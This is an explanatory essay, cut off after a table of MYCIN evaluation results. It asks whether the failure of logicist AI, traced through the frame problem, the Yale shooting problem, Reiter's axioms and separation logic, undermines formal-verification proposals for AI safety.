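# What the decline of logicist AI implies for formal verification in AI safety

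## What logicist AI was, and why its decline is held against verified AI

Logicist AI was a research programme, strongest from the 1950s to the 1980s, that tried to build intelligent machines by stating knowledge as sentences of formal logic and having the machine deduce from them what to do. Formal verification uses much of the same logic to prove that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have used it for decades on critical software, including the software of Mars landers. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed extending it to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to show, by a proof or by a bound on a probability, that an AI system's effects stay within acceptable limits. Either one requires a world model,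 a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings.

That requirement invites a comparison with the older programme, and the comparison yields an argument:

1. Logicist AI failed because nobody could describe the open world adequately in formal logic.
2. Provably safe AI needs an adequate formal description of the open world.
3. Therefore provably safe AI will fail too.

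The "open world" means settings such as a street or a hospital where, unlike on a chessboard, nobody has listed the possible events in advance.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) defends something close to the second premise and the conclusion, arguing that proofs "work on symbol systems not on the world". His evidence comes from physics, biology and current engineering practice, not the history of AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by someone who co-wrote the 2024 plan, counts his essay among the two most substantive critiques so far.

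Both premises are open to question. The first is a causal claim about history, and research programmes can end because they were too expensive or promised too much, as well as because their goal was impossible. The second depends on what the proposals ask for. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", but they add that it need not be a complete model of the world. The argument therefore depends largely on what "adequate" means. A machine may need a far larger description of the world to find its way through ordinary life than we need to prove that a pump never exceeds a certain pressure, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

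### Formal languages, axioms and proofs

A formal language has a fixed list of symbols and fixed rules for combining them, so that a machine can tell from shape alone whether a string of symbols is a sentence. *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, has such a language. In it "p ∨ q" means that p is true, or q, or both, and "p ⊃ q" means that p implies q. An axiom is a sentence that one accepts without proof. Two of the axioms in *Principia* are:

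- q ⊃ (p ∨ q)
- (p ∨ q) ⊃ (q ∨ p)

The two axioms mean that if q is true then "p or q" is true, and that the order of p and q makes no difference. A rule of inference permits a step from sentences we already have to a new one. The rule of detachment permits the step from p and p ⊃ q to q, and the rule of chaining permits the step from p ⊃ q and q ⊃ r to p ⊃ r. Chaining the two axioms gives q ⊃ (q ∨ p). A deduction, or proof, is a list of sentences in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

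A rule is sound if it never leads from true sentences to a false one, and a proof is sound if all its rules are. Unsound rules are easy to write by accident. In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) rebuilt and ran two early versions of the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of the theorems in *Principia*, and found an unsound rule in a teaching version from 1963. Wherever a connective joined q to r, and r implied s, the program concluded that the same connective joined q to s. This works when the connective is "or" but not when it is "exactly when". If q and r are false and s is true, both premises of the "exactly when" version hold but the conclusion is false. Using this rule, the program printed a proof of a theorem that the program's inventors had explained it could never prove. The faulty rule did no harm there because the theorem was an "or" sentence.

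A sound proof guarantees that its conclusion is true wherever its axioms are true. The axioms of pure logic are true everywhere, but when axioms describe a road or a patient, someone has to check them against the facts, because further deduction can't show whether they are true.

### The rise and decline of the programme

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon devised the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. They first tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, children and graduate students acting as the parts of the computer. Moews and Shrager date the first machine proof to August 1956. The program went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, and its proof of a later theorem was shorter than the book's. Because the program dealt only with logic, nobody had to check whether its axioms described the world accurately.

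John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted to apply the method to everyday life. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed an "advice taker", a program that would deduce its next action from facts people stated about its situation and its goal. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises state, among other things, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk within the home and drive within the county. The program is to derive the sentence *do(go(desk, car, walking))* from these premises, and deriving it causes the program to act.

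McCarthy read the paper at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report that he and Minsky wrote soon afterwards. In the discussion, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked it. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, and why the premises left out the time of the flight and the distance to the airport. He doubted that any program could pick out, from all the facts in the universe, those that matter for a given problem, and he thought that a deductively sound version of the airport argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex. McCarthy replied that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed". He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he held that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them there would make the model easy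 to enlarge. The first premise of the argument from decline is close to the claim that Bar-Hillel was right about this and McCarthy was wrong.

The model proved hard to enlarge. One obstacle was the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. The historian Thomas Haigh describes what followed in two 2024 columns for *Communications of the ACM*, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* and *Between the Booms*. During the 1970s researchers shifted their effort from general reasoning to the representation of knowledge, and in the 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe funded much of the boom. Buyers then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the software that was meant to replace experts. DARPA, the American military research agency,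 dropped its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Haigh argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s and that the funding collapse popular histories place in that decade never happened.

Other methods took the place of logicist AI. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl presented in a 1988 book, replaced sentences that are either true or false with degrees of belief that change as data arrive. IBM's speech recognisers learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow others, and by about 1992 statistical parsing had displaced hand-written rules in language processing. Neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no written rules, took over in the 2010s.

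This history only partly supports the first premise. Expert systems covered narrow fields and often departed from strict logic, for instance by attaching rough estimates of confidence to their conclusions. Haigh explains their commercial failure mainly by the cost of skilled staff. That cost could be a symptom of a problem with the logic, since rules that never quite fit need constant repair, and insiders such as Drew McDermott, who broke with the programme in 1987, blamed the logic itself. But booms also collapse for reasons unrelated to logic. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* draws lessons from the expert-systems bust for the boom in large language models, which are about as far from McCarthy's design as any AI so far.

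Much of the technology outlived the programme. Researchers still build automated theorem provers, the descendants of the Logic Theorist, and planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Constraint solvers find values that satisfy a list of conditions, as in timetabling, and Haigh notes that they were widely used in industry from the early 2000s. Companies kept their encoded rules under the name "business logic". Mathematicians and software engineers use proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof with a small trusted program. Before any of these tools can be used, a person or another program must put the problem into formal terms.

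### Reasoning by logic and checking by logic

In McCarthy's design, the machine thinks by deduction. It stores its knowledge as sentences, selects the relevant ones, derives an action from them and performs it. If a fact is missing or the search takes too long, it does the wrong thing or nothing.

Verification applies logic to a system from outside, so the system itself may be a neural network that contains no logical sentences. Somebody produces a proof about the system, and a checker goes through it line by line. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly leave open how developers make the AI, and they would accept a guarantee for a system whose inner workings nobody understands. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of their paper, described a more ambitious use in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. An untrusted AI would hand over a design with a proof that the design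 meets stated goals, and a trusted system would check the proof, which takes little compute, before anyone used the design.

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The Logic Theorist failed to prove 14 of its 52 theorems, although Whitehead and Russell had already published proofs of them. A program that only had to check those proofs, written out in full, would have needed no search. This greatly weakens Bar-Hillel's worry about relevance. The people who write a safety proof choose its premises beforehand and can spend months on the choice. They may still overlook something, but the machine does not have to sift millions of facts each time it acts.

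Bar-Hillel's other complaint, that the premises did not match the world, still applies fully, and in one respect it is more serious for verification. McCarthy pointed out that his program was supposed to deduce "walk to the car", not "I am at the airport". A traveller who finds a flat tyre can change the plan, but a safety proof has to establish the equivalent of "I am at the airport". As Dalrymple and colleagues observe, without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and harm usually lies in what happens after the output. If a premise about the world is false, the guarantee about the outcome no longer holds.

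### A robot and a door

Suppose that a robot in a corridor has to enter a room through a swing door without hitting the door. Its program is to push the door, straighten its wheels and drive through. The engineers write down three axioms:

- The door is closed at the start.
- If the robot pushes the closed door, the door is open a moment later.
- The door stays as it is unless the robot pushes it.

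The specification is that the robot never drives forward while the door is closed. A proof assistant would immediately accept the following proof. The door is open after the push, by the second axiom. Straightening the wheels is not a push, so by the third axiom the door is still open when the robot has finished straightening them. The robot drives forward only then, so it does so only while the door is open.

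One afternoon a draught blows the door shut while the robot is straightening its wheels, and the robot drives into it. Every step of the proof was correct, but the third axiom was false of that corridor, and rechecking the proof would not have revealed this. Model adequacy is how well a formal model matches the real thing, and people can establish it only by looking at the real thing. Early robots ran the same risk. According to Haigh, SRI's Shakey turned its sensor readings into a model of the room, planned inside the model, and then tried to carry out the plan in the room.

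The engineers can protect themselves by assuming less. They can change the third axiom so that the door may open or close at any moment, whatever the robot does. This model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real door can do and more, so any program that is safe in the model is safe in the corridor. The old program can no longer be proved safe. A program that watches the door and moves slowly enough to stop can be, given further axioms about the camera and the brakes, and its proof holds whether a draught, a child or a caretaker moves the door. However, nobody can now prove that the robot ever enters the room, because the model allows the door to stay shut forever. The axiom about the camera may also be false for a glass door.

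So the value of such a proof depends on things outside the proof, beginning with who writes the model and who judges whether it fits. In the corridor, the engineers did both. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that for AI systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, and a machine would then have to learn it.

The set of possible events in *Principia* is closed by construction. Terry Winograd also closed the set in SHRDLU, his 1971 program that answered questions in English about a simulated table of blocks, though Haigh reports that Winograd later judged the program unreliable even in that setting. Nobody can close the set on the internet. A commenter in the discussion of Dickson's essay granted that a programmer can prove code free of certain flaws, but asked how anyone could specify that the code will never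 trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would have to cover every system the code might interact with.

A slow robot that bumps into a door because of a false axiom can back away and try again, with no more than a scratch. Where a first failure would be a disaster, someone has to notice that an assumption has failed before the harm is done. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a designer's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and they want the relevant parts of the world model to be open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs.

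## The frame problem and the Yale shooting problem

The robot's engineers needed an axiom stating that the door stays as it is unless the robot pushes it. Hardly anyone would think to state this, but the proof fails without it. In the 1960s, researchers in logicist AI found that even a modest description of a changing world needs thousands of such axioms. They called this the frame problem, and their attempts to solve it show what a logical description of change has to assume.

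### The situation calculus

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) set out the situation calculus, the notation that much of this work used. McCarthy and Hayes wrote it partly to answer Bar-Hillel, who had complained in 1958 that the advice taker involved philosophical presuppositions.

A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the theory contains only particular facts about situations. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as whether a gun is loaded. Formally, it is a function of the situation. For example, raining(x, s) is true exactly when it is raining at place x in situation s. McCarthy and Hayes wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation after person p carries out action σ in situation s. Later authors often write do(a, s) for the situation that results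 from action a in situation s. In McCarthy's airport example "do" marked a command, but here do(a, s) is a situation. If S0 is the starting situation, then do(wait, do(load, S0)) is the situation after someone has loaded a gun and then waited.

An effect axiom describes what an action changes. In one of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, if a person standing at a safe has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key.

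The problem appeared in an example in which a person tries to talk to someone by looking up their number in the telephone book and then dialling it. The premises include that the caller has a telephone and a telephone book, that the other person is at home and is in the book, that looking up a number gives the caller knowledge of it, and that dialling the number of someone who is at home leads to a conversation. It does not follow that the two will talk, because no premise implies that, after looking up the number, the caller still has the telephone or that the other person is still at home. McCarthy and Hayes rewrote the premise about looking up numbers to say that these two facts stay true afterwards, an addition they called "quite ad hoc".

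A better search method would not have fixed the telephone proof, which lacks necessary premises. McCarthy and Hayes were designing what they called a Missouri program, after the motto "Show me", which would check proof steps supplied by a person instead of searching for proofs itself. Even this program would have to reject the telephone proof, because a person cannot derive the conclusion from the stated premises either.

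### Counting the axioms

A frame axiom states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. With 100 actions and 200 fluents, that is 20,000. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, put the number at about twice that, or 40,000, because one axiom has to carry forward the fact that the gun is loaded and another the fact that it is not.

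Nearly all these axioms are trivial. If each action changes three fluents, then only 300 of the 20,000 pairs of an action and a fluent involve any change. The other 98.5% are pairs like moving a box and the box's colour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. Without the trivial axioms, we can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, since the move might have changed its colour. Each fluent added to the domain above may require another 200 axioms.

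Frame axioms can also be false. The axiom that moving an object does not change its colour fails when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If we add the fact that the paint changes the object's colour, the axiom still implies the old colour, so the theory contains a contradiction. People instead assume that things stay the same until they learn otherwise.

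### Circumscription

McCarthy tried to capture this habit with circumscription, a method for assuming that as little as possible is abnormal. It relies on the logician's notion of a model. A model of some axioms is any complete state of affairs in which all of them are true, which is different from an engineer's world model. Most sets of axioms have many models, and a sentence follows from the axioms if it is true in every one.

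Circumscription keeps only the minimal models of a set of axioms. The axioms include a predicate, usually written Ab for "abnormal", and a model is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own, whatever else differs between the two. A conclusion then follows if it is true in every minimal model, even if it is false in other models.

Suppose a student meets her adviser on every Thursday that is not abnormal. The axioms don't imply that next Thursday is abnormal, so in every minimal model it is normal and the meeting takes place. If we add that the adviser will be away that day, next Thursday is abnormal in every model, and we can no longer conclude that they will meet. A logic is nonmonotonic if adding premises can remove conclusions.

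Circumscription needs just one general axiom for the frame problem: if a fact is true before an event and is not abnormal with respect to that event, it is true afterwards. Circumscribing the abnormality predicate, Ab, was supposed to replace the 40,000 frame axioms.

### Load, wait, shoot

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both then at Yale, checked whether it did. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that logicians had studied the technical properties of nonmonotonic logics while practitioners used default rules by intuition, and that hardly anyone had tested whether the logics gave the intended answers. Their test has four axioms:

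1. A certain person is alive in S0.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Facts that are not abnormal with respect to an event persist through it.

In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a victim whom later writers named Fred. No axiom connects waiting with any change, so Hanks and McDermott intended the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die.

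To find a minimal model, we can start at the beginning and assume that everything is normal for as long as possible. Fred stays alive while someone loads the gun. Nothing forces an abnormality during the wait, so the gun stays loaded. At the shot, axiom 3 forces one abnormality, and Fred dies.

We can also work backwards from the shot. Nothing yet forces an abnormality there, so we assume there is none and Fred survives. The gun then cannot have been loaded when the shot came, by the contrapositive of axiom 3. But it was loaded just before the wait, by axiom 2, so being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to the wait, by axiom 4. In this model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

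| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead | Fred's being alive, at the shot |
| Unloading model | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded | Fred alive | The gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Each model has exactly one abnormality in this sequence of events. The abnormalities are different, so neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, and both models are minimal. Circumscription therefore allows both, and we cannot deduce whether Fred is alive or dead at the end.

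Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics and with a different notation for time. They traced the problem to the idea of minimality. People favour the model in which abnormal things happen as late as possible, an ordering that Yoav Shoham called chronological minimality, but circumscription compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when they occur.

Vladimir Lifschitz soon extended circumscription so that one could write this preference into it. Hanks and McDermott objected that someone now had to work out which answers were right and then choose the formula that produced them: "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around". They also pointed out that the preference is not always right. If years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. McDermott broke with logicist AI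 the following year.

The four axioms described guns correctly, but the rule for filling in what they left out did not do what its users believed it did. Hanks and McDermott could see this only because they already knew what should happen to Fred. They warned that working out what circumscription implies at all can be very hard in a reasonably large theory. Someone who writes a specification for a large system faces a similar danger, since a formula can fail to express what its author intended, and there may be no obvious right answer to check it against.

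For a safety proof, circumscription has a worse defect than the one Hanks and McDermott found. It discards possibilities because they are abnormal, as accidents are. For example, it excludes a story in which the gun unloads during the wait and Fred dies of a heart attack, because that story contains two abnormalities when one would be enough.

### The successor state axiom

Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991 that needs no assumptions about normality. Lespérance and colleagues, Reiter among them, explain how it works. For each fluent F we collect all the known effects. Let γ⁺(a, s) be the condition under which action a makes F true in situation s, and let γ⁻(a, s) be the condition under which a makes F false. The two conditions must never be true together. The successor state axiom for F is:

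F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here ≡ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". After an action, F is true exactly when the action made it true, or when it was true already and the action did not make it false. (The full version applies only to actions that are possible in s.)

Suppose that the gun holds a single cartridge, so that loading fills it and shooting empties it. Then γ⁺ for "loaded" is a = load, and γ⁻ is a = shoot. No action in the story revives the dead, so "alive" has no γ⁺. The axioms are:

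- Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)
- Alive(do(a, s)) ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after the first action because that action was "load". Waiting is not shooting, so after the wait the gun is still loaded and Fred is still alive. The gun is therefore loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies. The unloading model no longer satisfies the axioms, because in it an action other than shooting unloads the gun. Ordinary deduction is enough to derive all of this, given a further axiom that loading, waiting and shooting are different actions.

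The domain with 100 actions and 200 fluents now needs 200 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 100 axioms stating when each action is possible. These 300 axioms, together with axioms stating that the actions are distinct, replace about 40,000 frame axioms.

Reiter's method depends on a completeness assumption. We can infer exactly when a fluent changes from a list of known effects only if the list includes every way the fluent can change. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* illustrates the method with a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it, which leaves out sunlight, smoke and a leaking roof. Schubert (1990) worked on a closely related method in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, whose subtitle limits the method to worlds with "fully specified actions". His opening example is a room in which a man, a robot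 and a cat are the only potential agents.

A safety engineer would use the gun axioms to prove that nobody gets hurt. The gun starts unloaded and none of the planned actions is "load", so the gun is still unloaded when someone pulls the trigger. If a visitor loads the gun, and the axioms have no action for visitors, the deduction is still valid but someone dies. The axiom about the robot's door failed for the same reason. The engineer can instead over-approximate by letting the gun become loaded at any moment, but can then no longer prove that pulling the trigger is harmless.

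### Indirect effects and unlisted obstacles

Two related problems make the list of causes harder to complete. One is the ramification problem, which is how to state an action's indirect effects without listing them under every action that can cause them. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too, so the successor state axiom for the spoon's position has to mention moving the cup, the tray under the cup, and the trolley under the tray. It would be more natural to state once that things move with their containers and derive the consequences. Lespérance and colleagues set such general laws aside in a footnote, which points to later work that compiles them into the successor state axioms.

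One practical project preferred a different solution because of indirect effects. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit when several parts of its control thrusters had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the state of the switch, and its other effects follow from rules about the circuits. The RCS Advisor used the frame default, a rule Reiter had proposed in 1980. Under this rule, if a fact is true before an action and can consistently be assumed true afterwards, one concludes that it is true afterwards.

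The Yale result had cast doubt on the frame default for years, although Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a different rule, about abnormality. Researchers later combined the default with effect rules that work in only one direction. These rules allow the inference from "the gun is loaded and someone shoots" to "Fred is dead", but not from "Fred is alive" back to "the gun was not loaded". The unintended outcome, in which the gun becomes unloaded and Fred survives, depends on that backward inference, so one-way rules leave only the intended outcome. By 2001 the default had efficient software and a serious application to a device that people had designed, with a known set of switches and wires.

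The qualification problem is that no one can list every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes returned to their telephone call and listed seven ways it could fail. Someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, the company may have printed the wrong number, the other person may have got a telephone only recently or may suddenly fall ill, and the telephone system may be out of order. One can add a condition to exclude each failure, but one can always think of more. They called this "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" and suggested an operator meaning "normally", but warned that the idea might prove useless.

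They also considered attaching a probability to every sentence but decided against it because people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers. The same objection applies to a safety guarantee that bounds a probability, unless someone has measured the quantities used to calculate the bound. Any proof that relies on a protective action also faces the qualification problem. A proof that a vehicle is safe because it brakes in time must assume everything that braking depends on, including dry brake pads and a road without ice.

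### Knowing what is relevant

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved", although a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, chance effects and continuous change. Researchers did find a concise way to state what an action does not change, though Reiter's 1991 axioms came after the AI boom had ended. This weakens the claim that logicist AI failed because nobody could describe the world in logic. The narrow frame problem slowed the programme, but it is poor evidence that the programme's goal was impossible.

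Philosophers had meanwhile applied the name "frame problem" to a broader problem. In 1978 Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly faithful to the world as it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after a given action. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers these questions only superficially related to the original difficulty. They do differ, because Reiter's axioms let us derive what follows from a list of causes, whereas Dennett and Fodor wanted to know how anyone decides which facts to consider.

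The robot with the teacup may also know the temperature of the room, the date, the colour of the teapot and many other things. It could leave alone every belief that its goal does not directly involve, which McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. This policy is fast, but it makes the robot overlook the spoon. Programmers could add rules for relevance, but relevance depends on the task. Being able to fill the cup matters if the robot is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because recognising the task also requires picking out relevant features in some wider context. Fodor compared the robot to Hamlet, who also had to work out when to stop thinking.

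McDermott answered that people overlook consequences too, so a robot need not be perfect. A rule of thumb that usually stops the search for consequences in the right place may be all any thinker has. Fodor replied that this leaves open how to draw the rule's boundary. His point has less force against today's language models, which routinely pick out relevant facts without a database of sentences or written rules of relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosophical problem owes much of its importance to the assumption that thinking is computation over explicit representations.

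McDermott's answer is also much less reassuring for a safety proof. Human judgement about relevance is good enough for making tea, because someone who forgets the spoon can go back for it. The people who write the axioms for a proof use the same judgement, and if they stop thinking too early, the proof does not cover what they missed.

Fodor also questioned whether most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so turning off the refrigerator changes a fact about every particle in the universe. This contrived example shows that inertia depends on which fluents we choose. Most actions change few facts in a description based on colours and positions. But if an engineer chooses "the total load on the grid" as a fluent, nearly every switch in the country changes it.

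### The frame rule in program verification

People who prove programs correct also face a frame problem. They usually write what a command does as {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, Q is true afterwards. The specification of a procedure that sorts one list should only need to describe that list. But a proof about the whole program must also establish that the procedure leaves every other list unchanged, and with 100 procedures and 200 pieces of data, there are again 20,000 pairs of procedure and data.

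McCarthy and Hayes had themselves suggested borrowing from programming to solve the frame problem. They would describe a journey to y as the assignment location(p) := y, since an assignment changes only the variable on its left. Real programs complicate this, because two variables can hold the address of the same memory cell. Suppose the cells at addresses x and y both contain 3, and a command writes 4 into the cell at x. If x and y are different addresses, the cell at y still contains 3. If they are the same address, it now contains 4. So we cannot simply add "and the cell at y contains 3" to both the precondition and the postcondition.

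Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, solves this with a stronger kind of "and". P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. The frame rule is:

from {P} C {Q} infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

In the example, write x ↦ 3 for a piece of memory that consists of one cell, at address x, containing 3, and write [x] := 4 for the command that puts 4 there. We first prove a specification that does not mention y:

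{x ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}

Taking y ↦ 3 as R, the frame rule gives:

{x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3}

The cell at y still contains 3, and nobody had to write an axiom about it. R could just as well have described a million other cells.

The rule is sound because {P} C {Q} in separation logic requires that, among the cells that exist when C starts, C touch only those that P describes. If our command had also written to the cell at y, we could not have proved the specification with x ↦ 3 alone. The command must also not reassign any variable that R mentions, such as y itself. Reiter's method requires someone to assert that the list of causes is complete, whereas here the verifier establishes this completeness from the program text. Programmers at Facebook have used automated tools based on this logic on tens of millions of lines of code.

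This works because a programming language has a fixed set of commands and defines what each one can change, so a memory cell keeps its contents unless a command writes to it. That holds only if nothing else on the machine changes the memory. A network card can write directly to the same memory, or a fault can flip a bit, and the verifier has to model those causes or assume they don't occur.

### Closed by design, open by nature

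Software that deals with other agents falls in between. Lespérance and colleagues designed a system in which programs arrange meetings for their users, and they had to decide what each program may assume about actions it cannot observe. If every action is public, the successor state axioms work as before, but that assumption is often false. If a program instead allows for any number of unobserved actions at every step, it loses its knowledge of everything those actions could affect, and the researchers expected that this would generally leave it knowing too little to be useful. Their system avoided this problem because only a user's own scheduling program can update that user's calendar. They had divided up the calendars so that nothing outside could change them, much as the ∗ divides up memory.

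Engineers can sometimes limit what can affect a physical system, for example by locking the gun in a cabinet or putting the pump in a sealed room. The list of causes then becomes short enough to check, though someone must also check that the lock or seal holds. When engineers cannot isolate the system, they can still use Reiter's axioms to avoid writing the 40,000 frame axioms, but they have no program text from which to prove that the list of causes is complete.

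A single controller can raise questions about both memory and the physical world. Suppose a program in a chemical plant writes "closed" to the memory cell for an outlet valve. A verifier can use the frame rule to prove that the cell for the inlet valve still contains "open". Whether the pressure between the valves rises depends on the pipes, and if the engineers forgot to write that down, a verifier can't derive it from rules about memory.

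## MYCIN, XCON and Cyc: writing down what experts and ordinary people know

If engineers forget to describe the pipes between two valves, someone who has worked with those pipes can often tell them what they missed. The builders of expert systems relied on such people. From the 1970s, they turned what specialists told them into hundreds or thousands of rules for one narrow job, without using a general theory of change like the situation calculus. Some of the programs worked well enough for researchers to test them against doctors and for a manufacturer to depend on one. Critics still called them brittle, meaning that they were competent inside a prepared domain but failed abruptly, often without warning, outside it.

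### One rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains how it worked. The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each has a premise and a conclusion, and one of them reads roughly as follows:

- If the organism is gram-negative, and it is shaped like a rod, and it grows in air, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

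"Gram-negative" is a result of a standard dye test, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The specialist who supplied the rule chose the 0.8, which is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (disproved) and 1 (certain). Facts about the patient had certainty factors too, and a doctor who was unsure of an answer could type one in.

Suppose MYCIN has recorded certainties of 1.0 for gram-negative, 0.8 for rod-shaped and 0.6 for growth in air. It takes the lowest, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise, multiplies it by the rule's own certainty of 0.8, and stores the conclusion with a certainty of 0.48. If any of the three facts had a certainty of 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have treated that condition as false and drawn no conclusion.

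If one rule supports a conclusion with certainty X and a second supports it with certainty Y, the program replaces X with X + Y(1 − X). For example, a second rule with certainty 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

MYCIN worked backwards from a single top rule, which was to recommend drugs if some organism needed treatment. To find out whether any organism did, it looked up the rules relevant to that question, then the rules relevant to their premises, and so on. When no rule could supply a fact, such as the part of the body a sample came from, it asked the doctor.

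None of this is sound deduction, because a rule marked 0.8 sometimes leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The combining formula can also count one mistake as two pieces of evidence, if two rules rely on the dye test and the laboratory got the test wrong.

Extracting the rules was slow, and people in the field came to call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. One specialist told the MYCIN team that he would ask about a certain kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, but that finding the lesions would then make him much surer. The team could express this only by putting the bacterium's identity in both the premise and the conclusion of a single rule. To establish the premise, the program would have invoked the same rule again in an endless loop, so the team had to write a special procedure that ran such rules only after all the others.

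The list of facts the rules could use was also short. In 1975 MYCIN had 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or a patient's allergies. Shortliffe wrote that their values would describe a patient completely only if the list covered everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

### Ten patients and eight judges

The MYCIN team did more than most of their contemporaries to test whether their rules matched reality. In an early study of blood infections, the judges knew which advice came from the program, and they disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

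A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers gave a written summary of each case to the program, which they did not modify for the test. They gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, who could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Each patient then had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, eight from these participants and the one the hospital had given.

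Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that a computer had written any of them. Each judge first chose a treatment, then marked every prescription as equivalent to that choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two marks.

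| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
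| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

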